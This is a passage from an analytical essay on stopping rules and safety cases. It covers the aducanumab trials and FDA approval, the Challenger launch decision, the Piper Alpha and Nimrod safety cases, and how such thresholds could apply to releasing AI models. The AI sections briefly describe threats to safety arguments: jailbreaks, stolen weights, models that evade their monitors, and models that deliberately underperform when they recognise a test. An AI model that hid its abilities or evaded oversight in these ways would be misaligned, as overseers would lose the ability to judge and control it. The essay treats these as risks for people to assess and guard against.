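The analysis used patients who could have completed 78 weeks by 26 December 2018, about 49% of those in EMERGE and 57% in ENGAGE. High-dose patients had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. Averaging the two results nearly cancelled them out, so the forecast benefit for future patients was close to zero. Conditional power fell below 20% throughout, the independent committee recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019.

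Patients' visits had continued until the day before Biogen announced it was stopping the trials, and the final data set had 65% more observations than the one the committee had used. In October 2019 Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded after all. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive* quoted the company's claim that "the result of the futility analysis was incorrect". High-dose patients in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo, which was statistically significant. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that scores worsened by 1.35 points on the high dose and 1.74 on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. ENGAGE still showed no benefit, with 2% more decline on the high dose than on placebo.

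### Which assumption failed

Biogen says both assumptions failed. The assumption that the two trials would have similar effects decided the outcome. When the company recalculated conditional power from the same interim data without pooling, it got 59% for the high dose in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. Because the EMERGE figure was above the 20% threshold, the trials would have continued.

The assumption of a constant effect was also doubtful, because Biogen had changed the treatment. About two-thirds of the patients carried a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling on the drug, and Biogen had capped the dose for carriers in the high-dose group at 6 milligrams per kilogram. In March 2017 it raised the cap to 10. Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure?* reported that 18% of the patients who enrolled before the change received all 14 doses at 10 milligrams per kilogram, compared with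 49% of those who enrolled after it. The interim analysis relied on the earlier patients. ENGAGE had also enrolled faster, so fewer of its patients got the higher dose.

Emerson argues that Biogen should have revised the futility rule when it changed the dose, and says he would have dropped the futility analysis entirely. If the drug worked and worked better at higher doses, as Biogen believed, later patients would do better than earlier ones, so the halfway results could not represent them. This is the strongest criticism of the rule because Biogen could have seen the problem 21 months before the data cutoff, without looking at any results.

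He also found the rule poorly specified. One version would stop the trials if the probability of *both* succeeding was below 20%, and another only if *each* had less than a 20% chance. EMERGE had a 59% chance and ENGAGE had 0%, so the trials would stop under the first version and continue under the second. Even in a field with exact statistics, two people could read one company's threshold and reach opposite decisions.

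The futility boundary was also nonbinding, so crossing it did not require anyone to stop the trials. By March 2019 there was perhaps 15% to 20% more information than the analysis had used. Emerson would have examined this additional information before acting, and he could not tell whether Biogen had done so. He would also have required conditional power below 1.5% in both trials at the halfway point, a far stricter test of futility than a 20% threshold.

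The forecast was wrong about EMERGE, but it may still have been right that aducanumab doesn't work. The dose change could plausibly explain why the two trials differed, but so could chance. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did worse than those on the low dose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more of the drug would have helped. However, lecanemab, a related antibody from Biogen and its partner Eisai, later slowed decline in a large trial and won full FDA approval, so a small benefit from aducanumab is plausible. Stopping both trials early meant losing about a quarter of the planned information, which would have given a clearer answer.

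### The dispute at the FDA

The FDA now had one positive trial and one negative one, both cut short. It usually expects two positive trials, which is a much stricter standard than one positive trial out of two. If a drug does nothing, the chance that both trials significantly favour it is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%. The chance that at least one does, which is the false-positive risk of relying on the better trial, is 1 − 0.975² ≈ 4.9%, roughly 80 times as high.

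The agency's own reviewers disagreed, as *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* describes. The clinical review called the effect in EMERGE "robust" and, on several measures, "exceptionally persuasive", but the statistical review questioned whether EMERGE still counted as an adequate and well-controlled study.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, criticised how the FDA handled this disagreement (Aduhelm is the drug's brand name). In the 12 months from July 2019, the agency and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges about the data. They then wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers. The FDA's internal review found the early contacts appropriate, but concluded that a joint document was the wrong approach when the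 agency's own offices disagreed so much.

In November 2020, ten of the 11 FDA advisers voted against approving aducanumab and one abstained. Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* reported that the advisers thought the positive trial was as likely to be the anomaly as the negative one, and praised the statistical review.

For nine months the FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval, which required evidence that it slowed patients' decline. After an internal council gave unfavourable feedback in April 2021, the agency switched to accelerated approval, which accepts a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It used the reduction in amyloid plaque as that measure and approved the drug on 7 June. It had never asked its advisers about this route, and three of them resigned.

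Accelerated approval was an established legal route, and there was a case for using it for a disease with so few treatments. But the drug had also cleared plaque in ENGAGE, where patients got no measurable benefit, so the new measure could not distinguish the trial that succeeded from the one that failed. The FDA also changed the measure after everyone had seen the results. Fixing a threshold beforehand is supposed to prevent such changes, yet a public regulator with no commercial stake in the drug made one here.

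Few patients took aducanumab after it was approved. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, then halved it. The drug earned $3 million in 2021, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to people in approved studies. On 31 January 2024 Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial that the FDA had required. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. As a result, no completed trial has settled whether the drug works.

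### What a stopping rule needs

Stopping rules depend on five conditions that a model release meets only in part.

| Condition | In a clinical trial | In a model release |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed outcome | Death, cancer or a standard score | For some capabilities, such as a working cyberattack, but not for how much harm is too much |
| A control group | Patients on placebo or the usual treatment | In uplift trials before release, but rarely once anyone can use the model |
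| Many similar patients | Hundreds or thousands | Many users for common misuse, but only one society for a catastrophe |
| Harms that appear during the trial | Often, as in the hormone trial | For fraud and routine hacking, but not for a first engineered pandemic |
| A treatment that stays the same | Usually | No, because developers update models and users find new tools and jailbreaks |

For common harms, a company could run something fairly close to a clinical trial. It could give a new model to a random half of its accounts, leave the rest on the old one, and compare how often each group attempted fraud or produced malware. It would withdraw the new model if the difference crossed a harm boundary set with alpha spending. The company would have to keep the model unchanged during the comparison or decide beforehand how an update would affect the rule, as Biogen failed to do for its dose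 change. Criminals might also open accounts in both groups, which would make the groups harder to compare.

This method does not work for the harms that most release thresholds address. The hormone trial crossed its stopping boundary after about 290 women had developed breast cancer, and it needed those cases to compare the two groups. A rule that takes effect only after an engineered pandemic is useless. Companies therefore have to measure a system's capabilities before release and infer the harm from them, so they lack the direct evidence that makes medical boundaries so exact.

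The arithmetic of repeated looks applies to AI, including pre-release tests. Suppose a safety test wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time, and a company retests after each round of fixes and releases the model the first time it passes. If the fixes achieve nothing and each test is independent, the model has a 22.6% chance of passing within five attempts. The company can correct for this by setting the number of attempts beforehand or by making the test stricter with each attempt.

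## The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger

NASA had flown the space shuttle only 24 times before it launched Challenger on 28 January 1986, whereas a stopping rule in a clinical trial draws on results from hundreds or thousands of patients. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers reversed the recommendation. The next morning was much colder than that of any earlier launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the evening's argument almost hour by hour from the testimony of those involved.

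### Why the seals needed warmth

Crews stacked each booster from sections at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint between the sections to keep hot gas inside. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the steel parts. But the pressure also bent the steel, widening the gap until it was fully open after about 0.6 seconds. If the ring didn't move fast enough to keep the gap sealed, hot gas could blow past the ring and destroy it. The second ring was a backup, but the bending could open its gap too.

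Cold rubber is hard and slow to spring back. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a cold joint to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart roughly as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended. The test left out the gas pressure that helps seat a ring in flight, so it exaggerated the danger, but it clearly showed that the ring recovered more slowly in the cold.

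Tests after the accident showed that the fit of the joint also affected whether the rings sealed. The Rogers Commission reported that rings in a joint with a 0.020-inch gap usually sealed even at 25°F. With a 0.004-inch gap, which squeezed the rings tightly in their grooves, they failed at 25°F and sealed consistently only at 55°F. The joint that failed on Challenger had an average gap of about 0.004 inches, and parts of it were probably near 28°F.

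### The limits that existed

NASA's Launch Commit Criteria, which listed the conditions for going ahead with a launch, contained no temperature limit for the booster joints. Thiokol and NASA staff knew of a range of 40 to 90°F for the booster motor, but they disagreed about what it covered. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, took it to apply to the average temperature of the propellant.

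| What | Written limit | Launch morning |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant, average temperature | 40–90°F | 57°F |
| Booster joints | None | About 28–31°F |
| Booster surface | None | As low as 8°F |
| Weather where ships would recover the boosters | Advisory only | Outside the limit |

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, called Mulloy's reading "asinine". The propellant was so massive and well insulated that several hours at 100 degrees below zero would cool it by only a few degrees. McDonald had assumed that the shuttle could not launch if any part of it would be colder than the temperature at which engineers had qualified that part. That rule would have been sensible, but nobody had written it down. The crew inspecting the launch pad for ice measured about 8°F on the right booster but did not report it, because there was no criterion for surface temperature.

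Flight-readiness reviews were supposed to catch what the criteria missed. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and the certificates went up through project managers at the NASA centres and the shuttle programme manager to the associate administrator in Washington. Challenger went through every step, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paperwork.

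### How seal damage became acceptable

The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. Hot gas first eroded one to a depth of 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and pointed to a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed. That left a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches.

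Officials also argued that the rings had a "safety factor of three", because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed. The physicist Richard Feynman rejected this use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

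NASA also waived a formal safety rule for the booster joint. The rule required a backup for any such part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint bent, and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. Headquarters waived the requirement the following March, about a week before the next flight. According to the Rogers Commission, managers at both NASA and Thiokol still treated the second ring as a backup in nearly all cases.

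In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its first ring had never sealed. That ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and only the second ring had held. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to stay in place until the problem was solved or there was good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He explained that the constraint required him to check before each launch that the damage was still within previous experience. Every flight with new damage enlarged that experience, so the check became easier to pass as the problem got worse.

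Even this weak check lapsed on 23 January 1986, when Marshall's tracking system recorded the O-ring problem as closed. Marshall had asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for a long time, and Thiokol's Brian Russell had proposed closing this one while he was still trying to fix it. Asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that recording the problem as closed was a mistake.

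### The conference of 27 January

The forecast for the next morning prompted a telephone conference between Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. The main discussion began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers presented the history of O-ring damage and explained that cold would make the rings slower to seal. Robert Lund, their vice president, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

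The recommendation had weaknesses. Boisjoly could not say how much more likely a failure was at 31°F, though he had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber recovered. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the 53°F flight had left far more soot, and that the soot was jet black. Mulloy had some evidence on his side, including two tests in which a full-size ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint.

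Mulloy also objected to the limit itself. He said Thiokol was proposing to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights under the old ones, and that NASA might then be unable to launch until April. Part of his objection was fair, since the engineers had taken 53°F from the flight records without calculating what temperature was safe, and a limit set under pressure can be wrong. But every earlier flight had met the proposed limit, including those launched in January, so it would hardly have grounded the shuttle until spring. Two days before the conference, the forecast had been for the mid-sixties.

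George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

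At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. In its fax, quoted in Cherry's University of Waterloo teaching handout *Challenger*, the company conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but called the temperature data inconclusive. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The officials with the final say did not hear about the dispute. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, because the weather at sea was outside a written limit and might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, and later explained that no launch criterion had been violated, so the matter belonged at his own level. The lack of a written limit therefore also determined who made the decision. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below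 53°F if he had known. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the conference.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Contractors were used to defending their claim that a part was ready to fly. Lund testified that Thiokol was instead trying that evening to show Marshall that the motor would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He recognised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

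When evidence is too weak to settle a question, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. The engineers could not show that the joint would fail at 31°F, and nobody could show that it would seal. The usual rule required proof that a launch was safe, so it would have prevented this one. The participants slipped into requiring proof that the launch was unsafe, which allowed it to proceed on the same evidence. The ASL-3 rule that Anthropic applied in 2025 instead put the burden on showing safety.

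Even perfect knowledge might not have allowed anyone to prove that the joints would fail. Feynman pointed out at the hearings that five of Challenger's joints had held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. If the true chance of disaster was, say, one in eight, the launch was indefensible even though it would probably have succeeded.

The burden of proof was reversed again the next morning, over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure that launching was safe, because nobody had launched in such conditions before. NASA's managers had calculations suggesting that the ice would miss the shuttle, and they did not hear a clear "no-go" from Rockwell. The Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but said NASA appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause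 the accident, but the episode shows that the reversal was not limited to the argument between Mulloy and Thiokol.

### What the flight records could have shown

The comparison that evening covered only flights with damaged seals. Seven of these flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, had damage in the joints between booster sections, and they showed no obvious pattern. Cherry suggests that people might have noticed a trend if the warmest of the seven had damaged one sealing ring instead of two.

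Damage appears related to temperature once the undamaged flights are included. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 250.

A change in NASA's leak tests could also have contributed to the damage. From 1984 NASA tested these joints at a higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings, and all four cold flights came after that change. But among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold ones and on only two of the 11 others. If temperature made no difference, chance would produce that pattern about 1% of the time.

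In a 1989 paper, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used all 23 flights with data to estimate the risk at 31°F. They used logistic regression, which relates the probability p that a ring suffers damage to the temperature t. For the six main rings in these joints, the fitted line is

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number damaged, out of six |
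|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 5% | 0.3 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

The joints had held on every earlier flight, even when damaged. Taking this into account, Dalal and colleagues estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure. Waiting until 60°F would have reduced the chance to about 2%.

These figures are very uncertain, because the launch temperature was 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record and the formula extends the same trend across that gap. Even if the trend held, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of damage at 31°F runs from about 16% to 99%. The statisticians also knew how the flight had ended when they chose the problem. NASA could have done the calculation in January 1986. It would have shown that the claim of no temperature effect was wrong and that nobody had grounds for confidence in launching at 31°F, but it would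 not have proved that Challenger would fail.

The table is also evidence against the engineers' own limit. The limit would have kept NASA to temperatures at which it had already flown, but the 53°F flight had the worst damage of the cold flights, and the formula suggests that another launch at that temperature would damage one or two rings.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

People at NASA disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing one ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If management's estimate were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24, and thought that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100.

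The 24 successful flights could not settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as management did. The clean record therefore favored management's figure only slightly. A numerical risk goal like the one nuclear regulators adopted later that year would have been little help, because whether NASA met it would have depended on whose estimate it used.

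### Pressure to launch, or habit

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly felt that pressure, and he had warned the previous summer that Thiokol might lose the contract to a competitor if it did not fix the seals. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's broader charge was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

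Pressure alone does not explain why the managers thought they could safely give in to it. Losing a shuttle would have been far worse for them than a delay, so they must have believed that the joints would hold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain that belief in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article on the book by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports her finding that many actions that looked like rule violations had followed NASA's rules. She described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which engineers and managers met an unexpected fault, analysed it, judged it tolerable and flew again, so that the next fault had to be worse to cause alarm.

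The history of the O-rings fits her account well, and so does that of the shuttle's main engines, which involved no late-night pressure from a customer on a contractor. NASA first required two sample engines to run for twice the time it wanted to certify. Feynman found that it eventually certified one set of turbine blades for as long as it had taken a crack to appear. Officials then defended the change by counting only a complete fracture as a failure.

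But the claim that people followed the rules is overstated. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager, and the Rogers Commission found that it had not. Vaughan's account is also less convincing for the final evening. Thiokol's engineers had tolerated the same damage for years, yet they refused to treat a launch at 31°F as normal. Habit probably explains why the managers found the engineers' case weak, but pressure better explains why they demanded proof from them that night instead of waiting for a warmer day.

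## Safety cases: from the Nimrod aircraft to AI models

NASA's contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly, but nobody had to explain on paper why Challenger's booster joints would seal at 31°F. In a safety case, the people responsible for a system give that kind of explanation. They argue, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, rather than checking it against a fixed pass mark. The burden of proof is on them. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which covers British military aircraft, says that a system is not presumed safe in the way a defendant is presumed innocent.

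This approach could suit AI, because a company can argue that the model it has built is safe instead of predicting years ahead which test result will matter. But someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin pump as an example. The safety case's top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and Hawkins defines each part of that claim. The pump is the device described in a particular design document. Routine use means following the user's guide to treat the conditions in the treatment guidelines. Adequately safe means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British standard, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain.

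Hawkins then divides the top claim into one claim for each hazard: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The writer keeps dividing until evidence can support each claim directly. For low blood sugar, the next layer might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose of insulin |
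| Argument | An overdose requires the controller and a separate dose limiter to fail together, and nothing can disable both |
| Evidence | Bench tests of the limiter, circuit diagrams and fault records from pumps in use |

People tend to neglect the argument because evidence is easier to collect. But a thousand successful tests of the limiter prove little if one voltage surge can disable both the limiter and the controller. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work in the 1950s underlies the standard ways of writing safety cases, called the reason that links evidence to a claim the warrant. He also wanted arguments to include rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would be false.

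The case covers only the stated use. A hospital that wanted to put a different drug in the pump would need a new argument, even if the pump hadn't changed.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

British law had required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965, but the best-known requirement followed a disaster on 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fires destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should make operators submit a safety case for each installation. Cullen also saw the safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe.

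Regulators had previously written detailed rules after each accident, but could not keep them up to date with the technology. Under the new regulations, which took effect in May 1993, the owner or operator had to show that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation in British waters until the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had accepted its safety case. This was a strict go/no-go threshold decided by an outside body, although how much risk reduction was enough was a matter of judgement.

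The evidence that it worked is encouraging but limited. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995 and reported a substantial reduction in risk. But the risk figures came from a small number of safety cases, so they were estimates that operators had submitted to win acceptance. Of the 21 companies that outside researchers surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. Managers generally liked the idea of safety cases but disliked the paperwork, and one complained of having to write separate cases for identical installations. The duty probably changed how companies thought about risk, but after two years it was harder to tell whether it had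 prevented accidents.

### How the Nimrod got its safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. It got into a bay beside one of the tanks, where a duct carrying very hot air set it alight. The manufacturers had created the danger through design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The aircraft caught fire even though the crew flew it correctly, and according to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of it failed.

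Four years before the accident, the Ministry of Defence had made safety cases compulsory for its aircraft to identify dangers like this one. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's case, and the ministry's own project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

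The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists some of the errors:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct operated only while the engines were starting | It operated routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none |
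| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | In 1988 there were 30 leaks from couplings in a year |

People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of this table from memory. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody at the aircraft's home base had worked on the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

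The case was also unfinished. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the duct, was both. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately withheld these figures from its customer and gave the impression that the task was complete. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.

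The project team then had to judge the remaining hazards, and it classed the duct fire as "Tolerable". In November 2004 the hot-air duct on another Nimrod had ruptured, which Haddon-Cave thought should have alerted people to the danger.

He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. NASA's managers had been similarly reassured by 24 shuttle flights. The people who wrote and approved the Nimrod's safety case believed they were documenting what they already knew, that the aircraft was safe, so they had little reason to read the case closely.

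A crude rule that nobody could sign while a potentially catastrophic hazard was open would have done better at the handover. Hazard H73 was open, so the rule would have blocked the signature, provided that somebody read far enough to find it. But it might only have delayed the signature, since the project team could close a hazard by calling it tolerable.

### The case against arguing for safety

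Haddon-Cave blamed the companies and officials involved, and believed that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees a more basic problem. In her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on the evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Because someone can always find an argument that a system is safe, even when it isn't, Leveson would not use such arguments to certify anything.

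Some people who work with safety cases support the objection. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection.

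Leveson overstates the evidence from Nimrod when she says the investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave did say that the military's safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into false security. But he spread the blame widely and recommended keeping safety cases in a slimmer form, and in 2017 he called them invaluable. Leveson has also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so comparing industries cannot show what the rules contributed.

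The psychological point still holds, and there are several proposals for dealing with it. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" and have the people who operate and maintain the equipment help to write them. Hawkins would have the writer stop after adding each layer of the argument, look for ways in which it might be wrong, decide how to deal with them and change the case before going further. An independent reviewer would then examine the result. Hawkins also separates the argument that the risk is low from the reasons for trusting that argument, such as the quality of the tests, because mixing them produces long documents in which the main reasoning is hard to find.

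A stronger remedy is to have a second team argue for the opposite conclusion. A competent engineer asked to show that the Nimrod was unsafe would have looked for places where fuel could meet something hot, and would have had a reason to inspect the bay. The bias then favours finding flaws. A manager still has to decide between the two arguments, and the second team needs enough time, access and status to challenge the first properly.

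QinetiQ's example shows that a reviewer's independence on paper is not enough. In a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes*, one critic of safety cases argued that reviewers have the same bias as the writers, and that prescriptive rules based on historical precedent would work better. Such rules may be better for boilers or railway signals, but they are little help with a danger that has no precedent, which is why AI researchers have become interested in safety cases despite their record.

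### Three ways to argue that an AI model is safe

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies commit to making safety cases at set points in a model's development and deployment. A company would choose its safeguards partly by how much confidence each case deserved, and revise its general policy based on what it learned. In September 2026 OpenAI argued for doing something similar before large reinforcement learning runs.

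Such a case can rest on three main kinds of argument:

| Argument | What the company has to show | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Incapability | The model cannot do the harmful task, even with expert prompting and extra tools | A missed ability, a new tool or a model that hides what it can do |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring and security would stop the harm | A new jailbreak, stolen weights or a model that evades its monitors |
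| Trustworthiness | The model would not cause the harm even if it had the chance | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |

Incapability is the most reassuring of these while it lasts. A model that cannot help with a biological weapon still cannot do so after a thief steals its weights or a customer jailbreaks it, so the company doesn't need to know who the attackers are or predict what they will try.

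But the argument depends on a gap between what the model can do and what the harm requires, and each new model narrows that gap. Once a model passes the easy tests, the company has to run harder and slower ones to show that it still lacks a necessary skill. Eventually the model passes those too, and the company has no tests left that can show this. By February 2026, Anthropic had largely run out of quick biological weapons tests that its models failed.

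More capable models also make the results harder to trust, because a model that can recognise a test might deliberately do badly.

A company in this position has to rely more on safeguards, as OpenAI did when it released Astra. It now has to consider every way round its defences, including ways that attackers have not yet invented. A safeguards argument also has to hold for as long as the model is in use. The argument fails completely if someone steals the weights, since a thief can remove the refusals and run the model without any filter or monitor.

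An argument from trustworthiness could in principle still hold as models become more capable. It would matter most for harm that a model might do on its own initiative, where the model could be working against the safeguards. Nobody yet knows how to make the argument well. One would expect a trustworthy model to behave well in tests, but also an untrustworthy one that knew it was being watched. An honest, well-meaning model could still help a user who lied about why they wanted the answer.

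All three arguments are harder to make for AI than for an insulin pump because people can use AI in so many ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a leading model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models. If nobody has listed a hazard, the safety case will contain no claim, argument or evidence about it, however carefully the company handles the others.

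### An argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to published safety cases for AI models. Its 2026 case on Claude Opus 4.6 and automated AI research has the standard three parts. Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk was very low, argued that the model could not yet replace its researchers, and relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees for evidence. METR, which reviewed the case externally, criticised the survey and identified a gap in the argument.

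The weakest step is probably the argument drawn from the survey, though the survey's small size attracts attention. Anthropic could have improved the survey by asking more people better questions. But even if a thousand employees had agreed that the model could not replace them, it might still have made each of them much faster, and Anthropic was worried about the pace of research. The argument about the pump has the same fault, since a pump can pass every limiter test and still have a shared weakness.

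METR did what an independent reviewer should do. It read the argument, saw unpublished material and found a missing step, whereas QinetiQ had approved the Nimrod reports without reading them. But METR could not delay the release. An oil company whose safety case had a missing step would have had to fix it before the Health and Safety Executive let it operate.

METR thought the model was acceptably safe but that Anthropic's published evidence did not show this. A company that reaches the right conclusion from a weak argument has no particular reason to expect its next conclusion to be right.

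### How much confidence is enough

A safety case still needs a threshold. Instead of deciding how high a model may score on a test, the reviewer has to decide how confident they must be in the argument that the model is safe.

Suppose a case has ten steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

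Most people would accept any one of those steps without much worry, yet the whole argument is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each step, and few claims about the behaviour of AI models justify that much confidence.

The 60% is the chance that the argument is sound. The model may be safe even if a step is wrong, but the reviewer then needs another reason to believe that it is safe.

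Steps in a real safety case are seldom independent. If the same testers produced the evidence for several steps, one bad habit could undermine them all. The effect of this overlap depends on whether the argument is a chain, in which the conclusion needs every step, or describes layers of protection, in which one working layer is enough. For example, a refusal, a filter or a human monitor could each stop an attack.

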